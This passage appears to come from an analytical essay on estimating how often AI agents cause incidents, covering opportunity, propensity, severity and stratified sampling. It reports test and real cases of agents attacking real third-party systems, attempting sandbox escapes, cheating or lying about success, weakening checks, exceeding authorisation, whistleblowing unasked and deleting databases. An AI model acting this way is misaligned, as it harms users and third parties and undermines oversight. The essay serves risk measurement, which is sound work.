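The incidents also show how one set of conditions can raise both opportunity and propensity. In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after failing to get what it needed from its intended target. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent first spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on that target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after the target became unreachable, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. The open internet connection gave the agents a harmful option, and being told they had no internet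 access made it easier for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

It is uncertain how much that assurance mattered. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

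### Unclear permission and clear warnings

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than realism. Anthropic reran parts of an incident in which the agent could already reach the real company's system, and changed the information the agent had received. This kept the opportunity the same, so any change in the results came from a change in propensity.

| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
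|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real and long established | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. The operator's note stopped the agent completely, whereas telling o3 not to cheat had hardly affected it. The models and tasks were different, so an evaluator can't assume that clearer instructions will reduce propensity by the same amount everywhere.

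Unclear permission probably raises opportunity as well. An operator who hasn't decided which systems the agent may use is less likely to have blocked its access to the ones it shouldn't use. If so, the episodes with the vaguest instructions will tend to offer the largest number of harmful options, and the agent will also be most willing to take them in those episodes.

Obvious danger can have the opposite effect. If a company puts banners like Anthropic's only on its production systems, propensity may fall as opportunity rises, as in the swapped version of the invented example.

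Safety training can also strengthen or weaken the correlation between opportunity and propensity, depending on the situations it covers. Anthropic has trained models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them only if they accepted failure. In Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5, the released version averaged 4.1 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and a version given more of this and similar training averaged 2.8. The scale doesn't measure harmful actions, but if the improvement carries over to them, this training should lower propensity in one of the situations where harmful options are most likely to arise.

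Training that concentrates on low-risk settings could leave misbehaviour in high-risk ones unchanged. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which training on human feedback removed misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An agent has few harmful options in casual chats, so removing misbehaviour there could lower average propensity a lot with little effect on the incident rate.

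Training models to be more capable can also increase cheating more on some types of task than on others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

### The staged replication

To test more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution is outside the exercise's stated limits. Anthropic measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action across 150 runs, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario gives the agent ordinary software work that it can't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in. A third is a simplified version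 of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| Scenario and behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag: severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Sandbox: attempted escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Hugging Face: attack on the simulated platform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three scenarios give the agent a harmful option, so these figures measure propensity. They vary greatly even for one model. Mythos 5's rate ranges from 82% in one scenario to 0% in another, although none of the tasks has an acceptable solution. The instructions in the Hugging Face scenario said that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count, which may have discouraged harmful attempts, but the scenarios also differ in many other ways. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same rate in the first scenario but differ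 by 15 percentage points in the second, so how they compare overall depends on the mix of tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70%.

Anthropic warns against reading the capture-the-flag rates as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor runs the simulation and tries to elicit misbehaviour, which probably produces higher rates than a fixed environment would. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or ambiguous authorization, arise in deployment. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly believed the situation was at least partly fake. It might behave differently if it thought real people would suffer.

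How often these conditions occur is unknown and could change the incident rate enormously. Suppose Mythos 5.1 does severe harm in 33% of the episodes that meet them. The incident rate is then about one in 30,000 episodes if one episode in 10,000 meets the conditions, but about one in 30 million if only one in ten million does.

The July rate of 43 per million doesn't describe ordinary use either. It accounts for how often real opportunities arose in Anthropic's tests, but unlike in most customers' work, agents in those tests were told to break into computers and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

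Dividing the six incidents by the staged propensity doesn't reliably estimate how many runs offered the harmful option, because the staged scenario isn't a representative sample of the situations in which the real incidents occurred. The estimate is about seven runs using Mythos 5's staged rate of 82%, but about 27 using the 22% rate of Opus 4.7, which was involved in four of the six incidents.

Some evidence on other kinds of misbehaviour comes from real use. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched coding transcripts for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. That is an incident rate, but it doesn't show how many of the other transcripts gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

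### Differences between subjects

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested whether propensity depends on the subject of the work, such as finance or medicine, using 12 models and 128 invented sets of company documents from 16 fields. The agent was asked to summarise the documents and write an internal log, but it also had tools for exporting, changing or deleting files and for sending email. The benchmark counts a run as misaligned if the agent uses any of these file tools or emails an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. That includes reporting serious wrongdoing to a regulator, which some people would approve of but the operator hadn't asked for.

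The misalignment rate was highest for environmental documents, at 42.5%, and lowest for labour rights documents, at 24.4%. Whether a document revealed wrongdoing made a bigger difference than its field. The rate was 47.5% for the half that did and 19.1% for the harmless half. The agent had the same kinds of tools in both cases, so these are differences in propensity.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models more sensitive to some kinds of harm than others. That is plausible, but each field had only eight sets of documents, all written by an AI model, and the environmental ones may have been more alarming. The evidence that safety training affects whistleblowing is better. When given documents that revealed wrongdoing, Google's Gemma-3-12B contacted outsiders in 43.4% of runs, compared with 6.9% for a version with its safety training removed. Safety training had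 apparently made the agent more likely to go beyond its instructions when it found signs of harm.

Differences of this size between fields would cause only a moderate error in the product of averages. If propensity always lies between 24.4% and 42.5%, its coefficient of variation can't exceed 0.28, whatever the mix of fields. Even with a perfect correlation and opportunities as uneven as in the invented example, the true rate would be at most 1.8 times the product. Individual models may vary more, since the benchmark's field-level rates are averages over all 12 models. The results suggest that analysts should not define strata by subject alone. Within a single task, clearer authorization reduced Opus 4.7's propensity from 69% to zero, which is far larger than the difference between environmental documents and labour rights.

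### Which factor each study measures

| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Thaman, standard and hard tasks | Propensity |
| Thaman, original and hardened environments | Product; hardening changes opportunity and perhaps propensity |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, eight settings | Propensity, except where a model lacks the skill to cheat |
| Keluskar and colleagues, 16 fields | Propensity |
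| Anthropic, reruns and staged scenarios | Propensity |
| Anthropic, July review | Product |
| METR's 2025 results for o3 | Product |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Product |
| AISI, cybersecurity evaluations | Product |
| METR, long tasks | Share of successful runs that involved cheating |

None of these studies measures the opportunity rate on its own, and neither does METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

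The evidence that propensity varies between tasks is much stronger than the evidence that opportunity varies with it. Experiments show that harder tasks and unclear permission can make agents readier to misbehave. It is reasonable to infer from how the incidents happened that the same conditions also give agents more harmful options, but nobody has counted those options across ordinary work. A company could start by using its own logs to record how often its agents receive tasks they can't complete or instructions that leave their permissions unclear, and what the agents could have accessed in those cases.

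## How users and permission levels add to the correlation

Two people can give the same agent the same task and run very different risks. Suppose both want old test accounts removed from a customer database. The careful user gives the agent a copy of the database and a list of the accounts. The hasty user connects it to the live system with an administrator's password and asks it to tidy up. Only the hasty user's agent can delete live customer data, and it has to guess what it may delete. Opportunity and propensity can therefore rise together across users, as they can across tasks.

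Opportunity and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Someone who connects many systems to an agent may know those systems well, give precise instructions and watch the agent closely. Anthropic has published the two largest studies of how users differ, both on its coding agent, Claude Code.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but nearly all of the work there is software engineering. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it analysed each tool call separately. Its model Claude classified the data from both sources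 because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

Claude Code users can let the agent carry out every action without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

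Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also mentions other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so auto-approval may have risen partly because people took time to change their settings. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Watching an agent doesn't fully replace approving its actions. A refusal stops an action before it starts, but an interruption usually comes after it has started. That may be soon enough when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong files, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

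The later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

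A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. A longer chain of actions gives a harmful option more chances to arise before the user checks again. But much of the gap comes from experts doing different work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic estimated 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

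Expertise could therefore raise opportunity through longer chains while lowering propensity through clearer instructions. The study measured the longer chains, the greater precision of the instructions, and whether sessions succeeded, but not whether the agent did harm. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

One outside dataset links heavy reliance on an agent to more security vulnerabilities. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. These developers objected to the agent's work about as often as the others did, after roughly 46% of prompts. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in their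 code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote everything themselves, so frequent objections evidently don't catch every problem. But writing a vulnerability by mistake is different from knowingly taking a harmful option, and the projects may also have differed.

### Risk and autonomy in real traffic

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls for the API part of its February study. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

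Multiplying the 27% of calls that have no human in the loop by the 0.8% that are irreversible gives 0.22%, but this is the share of calls that are both only if people are involved equally often in reversible and irreversible actions. From the two averages alone, the share could be anything from zero to 0.8%. Human involvement ranged from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. If irreversible actions occur mainly in complex tasks, the true share is probably above 0.22%, but if people take special care over irreversible steps, it could be well below.

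Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was working. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Most clusters were low in risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few clusters scored high on both, but some did. These are some of the extremes that it published:

| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
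|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking automatically that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic chose these clusters because they were extreme, so they can't show whether risk and autonomy rise together overall. Neither score measures opportunity or propensity. The risk score describes how bad the consequences could be, so it is closer to severity, and an agent can work very independently without being willing to do harm. The sample also counts tool calls rather than episodes, so a deployment that makes thousands of small file edits counts far more than one that does its job in three steps.

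Many of the riskiest clusters look like security evaluations, in which someone is provoking the agent on purpose. A small group of such users can dominate the incident rate. Suppose a company's security staff run 0.1% of all episodes and get the agent to take the harmful option in half of them. They add 500 incidents per million episodes, more than five times as many as all the routine coding in the invented example. Unless the analyst puts these tests in a separate stratum, the company's incident rate will rise and fall with its testing schedule.

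### What a permission level changes

A permission level can change which harmful options exist, whether an agent's attempt succeeds, and how much damage follows. The same setting may do all three, but each effect enters the calculation in a different place.

An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, so limits on access lower the opportunity rate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with three permission levels. At the "assist" level, the agent only proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before it writes elsewhere or submits a job. The developers added the rule about other folders because an unsupervised edit there could alter the agent's own permissions, which would give it more opportunities to do harm.

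An approval requirement still lets an agent attempt an action and stops only the attempts that somebody refuses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that run-time approval and scope limits are the most widely deployed controls in industry. Products often combine the two under one label, such as "restricted mode", so an analyst may have to work out which parts of a mode remove options and which only require approval.

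Permissions also affect severity. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete the backups as well as the database. Without access to the backups, it could still have deleted the live data, and the incident rate would have been the same, but recovery would probably have been easier.

People choose permission levels partly based on how dangerous the setting is, so permission and danger could be negatively correlated. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine. If they do as they say, they give the broadest permissions to the agents that can do the least damage.

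The respondents may be less careful in practice than their answers suggest. A third of them (33.6%) admitted they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. That figure doesn't separate sessions in a sealed test environment from sessions on a live server, so it can't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

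### Attempts and completed actions

An agent that asks to delete a database and meets a refusal has attempted the harmful action without completing it. If an incident means a completed action, propensity splits into two parts:

propensity = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt goes through

The second probability must be averaged over harmful attempts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to a dangerous one.

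Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, but an independent experiment found weak review too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests.

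Participants in that experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information. They approved 39 of the 120 when they could see a chronological log, and 29 when a display organised the same facts around the consequences of the action. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests overall.

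In the invented example, the testers' refusal rate would reduce 4,095 attempted deletions per million episodes to about 3,540 completed ones. If refusals become less common in long sessions, and infrastructure work tends to involve long sessions, review will be weakest where the agent makes most of its attempts. Multiplying by the average refusal rate would then underestimate the risk, for the same reason that multiplying average opportunity by average propensity does.

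Counting only completed actions leaves out much of what an agent was willing to do. Inside Anthropic, Claude once queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another time, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it both times. An estimate of the agent's propensity to attempt harm should include these cases, though a measure of the harm that occurred should not. If a user later turns the check off, similar attempts will become incidents.

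*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, and in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. A record of completed tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent stayed within its limits.

### Adding severity to the product

So far each incident has counted equally. Suppose that in the invented example an incident in routine coding does 1 unit of harm and one in infrastructure administration does 50. The average severity over all episodes is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 units. Multiplying the three averages gives

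2.95% × 1.95% × 3.45 = 0.00198 units per episode

or about 1,985 units per million episodes. The actual harm is 95 × 1 + 4,000 × 50 = 200,095 units, about 100 times as much.

The earlier error accounts for a factor of 7.1. The other factor of 14.2 arises because the evaluator averaged severity over episodes, 95% of which are routine, when 98% of incidents happen in infrastructure work. Averaged over incidents, severity is 48.9 units. An exact product therefore needs a different weighting at each step:

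expected harm = opportunity rate × propensity averaged over opportunities × severity averaged over incidents

Correcting for the factors in pairs would not have been enough. Write s̄ for the average severity and f for an episode's deviation from it, alongside the deviations d and e for opportunity and propensity. Multiplying out (ō + d)(p̄ + e)(s̄ + f) and averaging gives

expected harm = ōp̄s̄ + s̄ × mean(de) + p̄ × mean(df) + ō × mean(ef) + mean(def)

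The three middle terms contain the covariances between pairs of factors and together contribute about 42,900 units per million episodes. The last term is large when the same episodes are far above average on all three factors. It contributes about 155,200 units, or 78% of the total, so an analyst who knew every pairwise correlation exactly would still miss most of the harm.

Severity and frequency can also move in opposite directions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and counted the problems that made developers complain or correct the agent. Agents built into a code editor caused 0.132 such problems per turn and command-line agents caused 0.051, so a ranking by this rate would favour the command-line agents.

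But when command-line agents did damage, it reached external systems in 7.82% of cases, against 1.60% for editor agents. The published percentages imply about 34 such cases in 8,343 command-line sessions and 15 in 12,231 editor sessions, so external damage was roughly three times as common per session with command-line agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents have broader reach, including deploying software and calling outside services. They also warn that the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

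Anthropic compared severe harm under different permission modes by grading Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where software reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of severe harm per session. Users also choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is more dangerous.

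### Why user group and permission level belong in one table

An analyst might sort episodes by user group in one table and by permission level in another. Neither table is enough if the danger lies in a particular combination. In this separate invented example, each row is a quarter of a company's episodes:

| Instructions | Access | Opportunity rate | Propensity | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
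| Precise | Limited | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Precise | Broad | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Vague | Limited | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Vague | Broad | 75% | 40% | 30% |

The true incident rate is the average of the last column, 8.25%. Multiplying the overall averages gives 30% × 15% = 4.5%. If the analyst separates users with precise instructions from those with vague ones, and multiplies average opportunity by average propensity within each group, her estimate rises to 6.0%. Separating episodes by access instead also gives 6.0%. Both estimates are too low because each grouping averages the dangerous combination with a safer one, and she gets the right figure only by using all four rows.

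She also needs to know how many episodes fall in each row. Suppose vague users still account for half the episodes and broad access for half, but vague users have broad access in 80% of their episodes and precise users in 20%. The incident rate is then 12.4%. If the two percentages are swapped, the rate is 4.1%, about a third as high, even though the separate totals for users and access are the same.

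Anthropic found that full auto-approval becomes twice as common as users gain experience, which is good evidence that users and permission levels are not matched at random. It is unknown whether the people who give agents the most freedom also give the vaguest instructions. The expertise study makes the opposite plausible, at least for experts, but it rated users' command of a particular task, while the February study measured time spent with the product. None of these studies reports harmful actions by user group and permission level together. A company could compile those figures from its own logs, but it would have to keep them up to date because users may grant broader permissions when a model improves.

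## Estimating the incident rate stratum by stratum

An evaluator with access to the logs can avoid the error in the product of averages by multiplying within each stratum before she adds anything up. She takes these steps in order:

1. Divide the episodes into strata by task type, user group and permission level.
2. Use the logs to find each stratum's share of all episodes.
3. Estimate each stratum's opportunity rate from a random sample of its logged episodes.
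4. Estimate each stratum's propensity from tests run under its own conditions, with the same tools, permissions and harness.
5. Multiply the share, the opportunity rate and the propensity within each stratum, then add the results.

With shares w₁, w₂, opportunity rates o₁, o₂ and propensities p₁, p₂, and so on for further strata:

incident rate = w₁o₁p₁ + w₂o₂p₂ + …

Survey statisticians call this a *stratified estimator*. Here it is for the running example, with invented counts that happen to match the true rates exactly:

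| Stratum | Share of episodes | Logged episodes with the option | Tests in which the agent took it | Incidents per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 95% | 10 of 1,000 | 5 of 500 | 95 |
| Infrastructure administration | 5% | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 500 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | | 4,095 |

The evaluator checked 1,000 logged episodes in each stratum. If she had drawn 1,000 at random from all the traffic, only about 50 would have been infrastructure work, too few to estimate the opportunity rate precisely in the stratum that matters most.

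Within a stratum, she should choose episodes at random instead of picking ones that look typical. The classic argument for this comes from Neyman (1934), in *Aspects of the Representative Method*. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had tried to estimate the natural increase of Italy's population from 29 of its 214 districts, chosen so that their averages on known characteristics matched the country's, and were unhappy with the results. Neyman pointed out that this method relies on a straight-line relation between those characteristics and the quantity being estimated. When he plotted average income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. An evaluator who picks scenarios so that their average length matches the logs relies on a similar assumption.

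### Choosing the strata

Good strata differ from one another in both opportunity and propensity, and neither varies much within a stratum. Splitting on something that affects only one factor doesn't change the estimate, because the product of averages is already exact when the other factor is constant.

The evidence on task types, users and permissions suggests some useful divisions, such as whether the agent has what it needs to finish the task, how clearly its permissions are stated, and which systems it can reach. Two harnesses built on the same model may also belong in separate strata, since *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, found that the same model behaved very differently across harnesses.

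An analyst must be able to assign each episode in both the logs and the tests to a stratum using only what was known before the agent started. "Episodes in which the agent went looking for credentials" is a poor stratum because its size depends on the agent's behaviour. A more cautious agent would have fewer such episodes, so the analyst could no longer treat each stratum's share of episodes as a description of the work.

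*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) argues that categories people define in advance may be incomplete or too coarse, and instead groups test questions that produce similar predictions from a model. These groups differ from model to model, which would make it hard to compare two agents on the same strata. Grouping questions by their text alone gave a similar overall picture of the paper's 19 benchmarks, so an evaluator could cluster task descriptions without running any agent.

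Stratifying by ten task types, three user groups and four permission levels produces 120 strata, so 1,000 tests spread evenly over them would give each about eight. Finer strata reduce the variation inside each one, but they also leave fewer tests for estimating each propensity.

The evaluator should fix the strata before she sees any test outcomes. Suppose an agent has a 5% propensity for harmful choices in each of 20 task types, and she tests each type 20 times. On average, about seven types will show no harmful choices, and there is a 79% chance that at least one will show a rate of 15% or more. If she bases her strata on these results, she will mistake chance variation for a difference between tasks.

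She could also choose a grouping that gives a convenient answer. In the running example, merging the two strata after 500 tests of each would give a pooled propensity of 10.5% and lower the estimate from 4,095 to about 3,100 per million. Recording the stratification rule in advance makes this harder to hide. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which sets out how to certify the reliability of groups of AI agents, has evaluators record the rule with the estimate, along with the sample size and the method for calculating uncertainty. If the results suggest a better grouping, she can adopt it and run fresh tests to check it.

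### Dividing a fixed number of tests

Suppose the evaluator can afford 1,000 tests and already knows the shares and opportunity rates well. A stratum's propensity enters the total multiplied by its share and its opportunity rate, so an error in the propensity is multiplied by the same amount. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard error, is therefore the sum over strata of

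(w × o)² × p(1 − p) / n

where n is the number of tests in the stratum. The p(1 − p) term measures how much single test results vary. It is largest when the agent takes the option half the time and zero when it always or never does.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, calculate how much one more test reduces the variance. Adding a test to a stratum that already has n multiplies that stratum's variance term by n/(n + 1). An evaluator who always places the next test where it reduces the total variance most ends up with the best possible allocation for any budget. In the running example, after 500 tests in each stratum, one more infrastructure test would reduce the variance about 72 times as much as one more routine test.

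The best allocation is reached when moving a test from one stratum to another would no longer help. The number of tests in each stratum is then proportional to

share × opportunity rate × √(p(1 − p))

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. The product is 0.0080 for infrastructure work (0.05 × 0.40 × 0.40) and 0.00095 for routine coding (0.95 × 0.01 × 0.0995). Infrastructure work should therefore get about 89% of the tests (0.0080 / 0.00895), though it makes up only 5% of the episodes.

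| How the evaluator divides 1,000 tests | Infrastructure tests | Routine tests | Standard error, per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share of episodes | 50 | 950 | 1,132 |
| Equally | 500 | 500 | 360 |
| By share of opportunities | 678 | 322 | 312 |
| Neyman allocation | 894 | 106 | 283 |

If she divided tests by share of episodes, she would need about 16,000 of them to match the precision of 1,000 under Neyman allocation.

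The third row is a sensible choice when she knows nothing about the propensities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on auditing AI outputs with limited human labour, derives proportional allocation and Neyman allocation from the same minimisation problem. Allocating tests in proportion to each stratum's weight gives the best guarantee that holds for any variability within the strata, but Neyman allocation does better if she knows that variability. Here, the weight on a stratum's propensity is its share times its opportunity rate, so proportional allocation means assigning tests in proportion to opportunities.

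Neyman allocation requires the propensities, which the tests are meant to estimate. Using a few pilot tests to estimate them first can misdirect the remaining tests. Ten pilot tests of infrastructure work would have an 11% chance of producing no harmful choices. The estimated variability would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further tests to the stratum that produces 98% of the incidents. Morikawa and colleagues found that allocations based directly on small pilots could have squared errors more than ten times as large as the ideal allocation's. Before placing each test, their method randomly draws a variability for each stratum from the range that is plausible given the results so far. A stratum with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another test. On a set of real online comments, this method kept the squared error within about 8% of the ideal.

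*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, cheaper model to guess how variable the results will be, and adds a constant of 0.75 to the square root so that no stratum gets too few tests. With that constant, the running example would send 74% of its tests to infrastructure work, and the standard error would rise only from 283 to 300 per million. Such a small loss is typical. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, proves that moderate departures from the best compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation lose little precision. An evaluator could base her own guess on an earlier version of the agent. A poor guess would make her estimate less precise but would not bias it, as long as every stratum gets some tests.

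Infrastructure tests may also cost more, because someone has to build a realistic server and database for each. When costs differ, Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's weight by the square root of its cost per test. If infrastructure tests cost four times as much as the others, their share of all tests falls from 89% to 81%.

All of this minimises the error in one estimated total, but an evaluator deciding whether to ship an update may need a different labelling design. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can result in seldom labelling the prompts that most limit how fast evidence for a decision builds up.

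### What remains inside a stratum

Stratifying removes the part of the bias that comes from differences between strata. Suppose infrastructure work, which the evaluator has treated as one stratum, really consists of two equal halves:

| Half of infrastructure work (invented figures) | Share of episodes | Opportunity rate | Propensity | Incidents per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent repairs | 2.5% | 70% | 35% | 6,125 |
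| Scheduled maintenance | 2.5% | 10% | 5% | 125 |

The stratum's opportunity rate still averages 40% and its propensity 20%, so her estimate remains 4,095 per million. The true rate is 6,345, the sum of the incidents from the two halves and the 95 from routine coding.

The *law of total covariance* accounts for the gap:

total covariance = covariance between the strata's averages + average covariance within strata

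The stratified estimate includes the covariance between strata (3,520 per million in the original example) but omits the covariance within them. In each half of the infrastructure work, opportunity differs from the stratum's average by 30 percentage points and propensity by 15, in the same direction. The product of these differences, 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, applies to 5% of episodes, so it adds 2,250 per million. The product of averages (575), the covariance between strata (3,520) and the covariance within them (2,250) add up to 6,345 per million.

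The averages for each stratum don't show how large this missing term is. With the same averages in both strata, the worst pairing within them would give 19,500 incidents per million, the same upper limit the evaluator had from the two overall averages alone.

She can reduce the problem by splitting the stratum, or by matching the mix of test scenarios to the mix of opportunities instead of the mix of episodes. Urgent repairs account for seven-eighths of the opportunities in infrastructure work. If they also make up seven-eighths of the test scenarios, the measured propensity is 31.25% and the estimate is exact, even if she doesn't split the stratum. One way to get this mix is to replay real traffic.

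There is good evidence that propensity varies a great deal between situations that an evaluator would probably group together. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 questions about each from a single instruction. They then estimated each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would get a harmful answer. Many questions had small but nonzero probabilities, and much of the risk often came from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

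Later work found that the chance of a harmful answer can differ greatly between rewordings of the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure very small probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. They applied this to 309 harmful questions and 25 rewordings of each, none of them designed to get around the model's safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked one rewording of that question.

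Some details matter much more than others. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of mathematics questions written from fixed templates. Failures were spread fairly evenly over names and places but concentrated at a few values of certain numbers.

These studies mostly used single questions, and Angell and colleagues tested only small open models, so propensity may vary more or less in agents on long tasks than it did here. Variation in propensity biases the estimate only if opportunity varies with it, as it does in the urgent repairs.

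Even without that bias, variation between scenarios affects how an evaluator should allocate her tests. Suppose she has 100 tests for infrastructure work and draws scenarios at random, half from each kind of work on average. If she runs 100 different scenarios once each, the standard error of the propensity is 4.0 percentage points. If she runs four scenarios 25 times each, it is 8.4 points, because repeating a scenario gives her no information about the ones she didn't choose. Repeated runs take less work to set up, but she shouldn't count them as independent samples of the stratum.

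### When no test shows harm

Suppose a newer agent completes 50 infrastructure tests without once taking the harmful option. Multiplying the stratum's opportunities by this observed propensity would give an incident rate of zero. But the true propensity could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. (The exact 95% upper limit is the p at which (1 − p)⁵⁰ equals 5%, or 5.8%. The rule is a good approximation when n is above 30.) With 20,000 infrastructure opportunities per million episodes, the stratum could still produce about 1,200 incidents. Lowering that upper limit to 100 incidents per million episodes would take 600 tests without a harmful choice.

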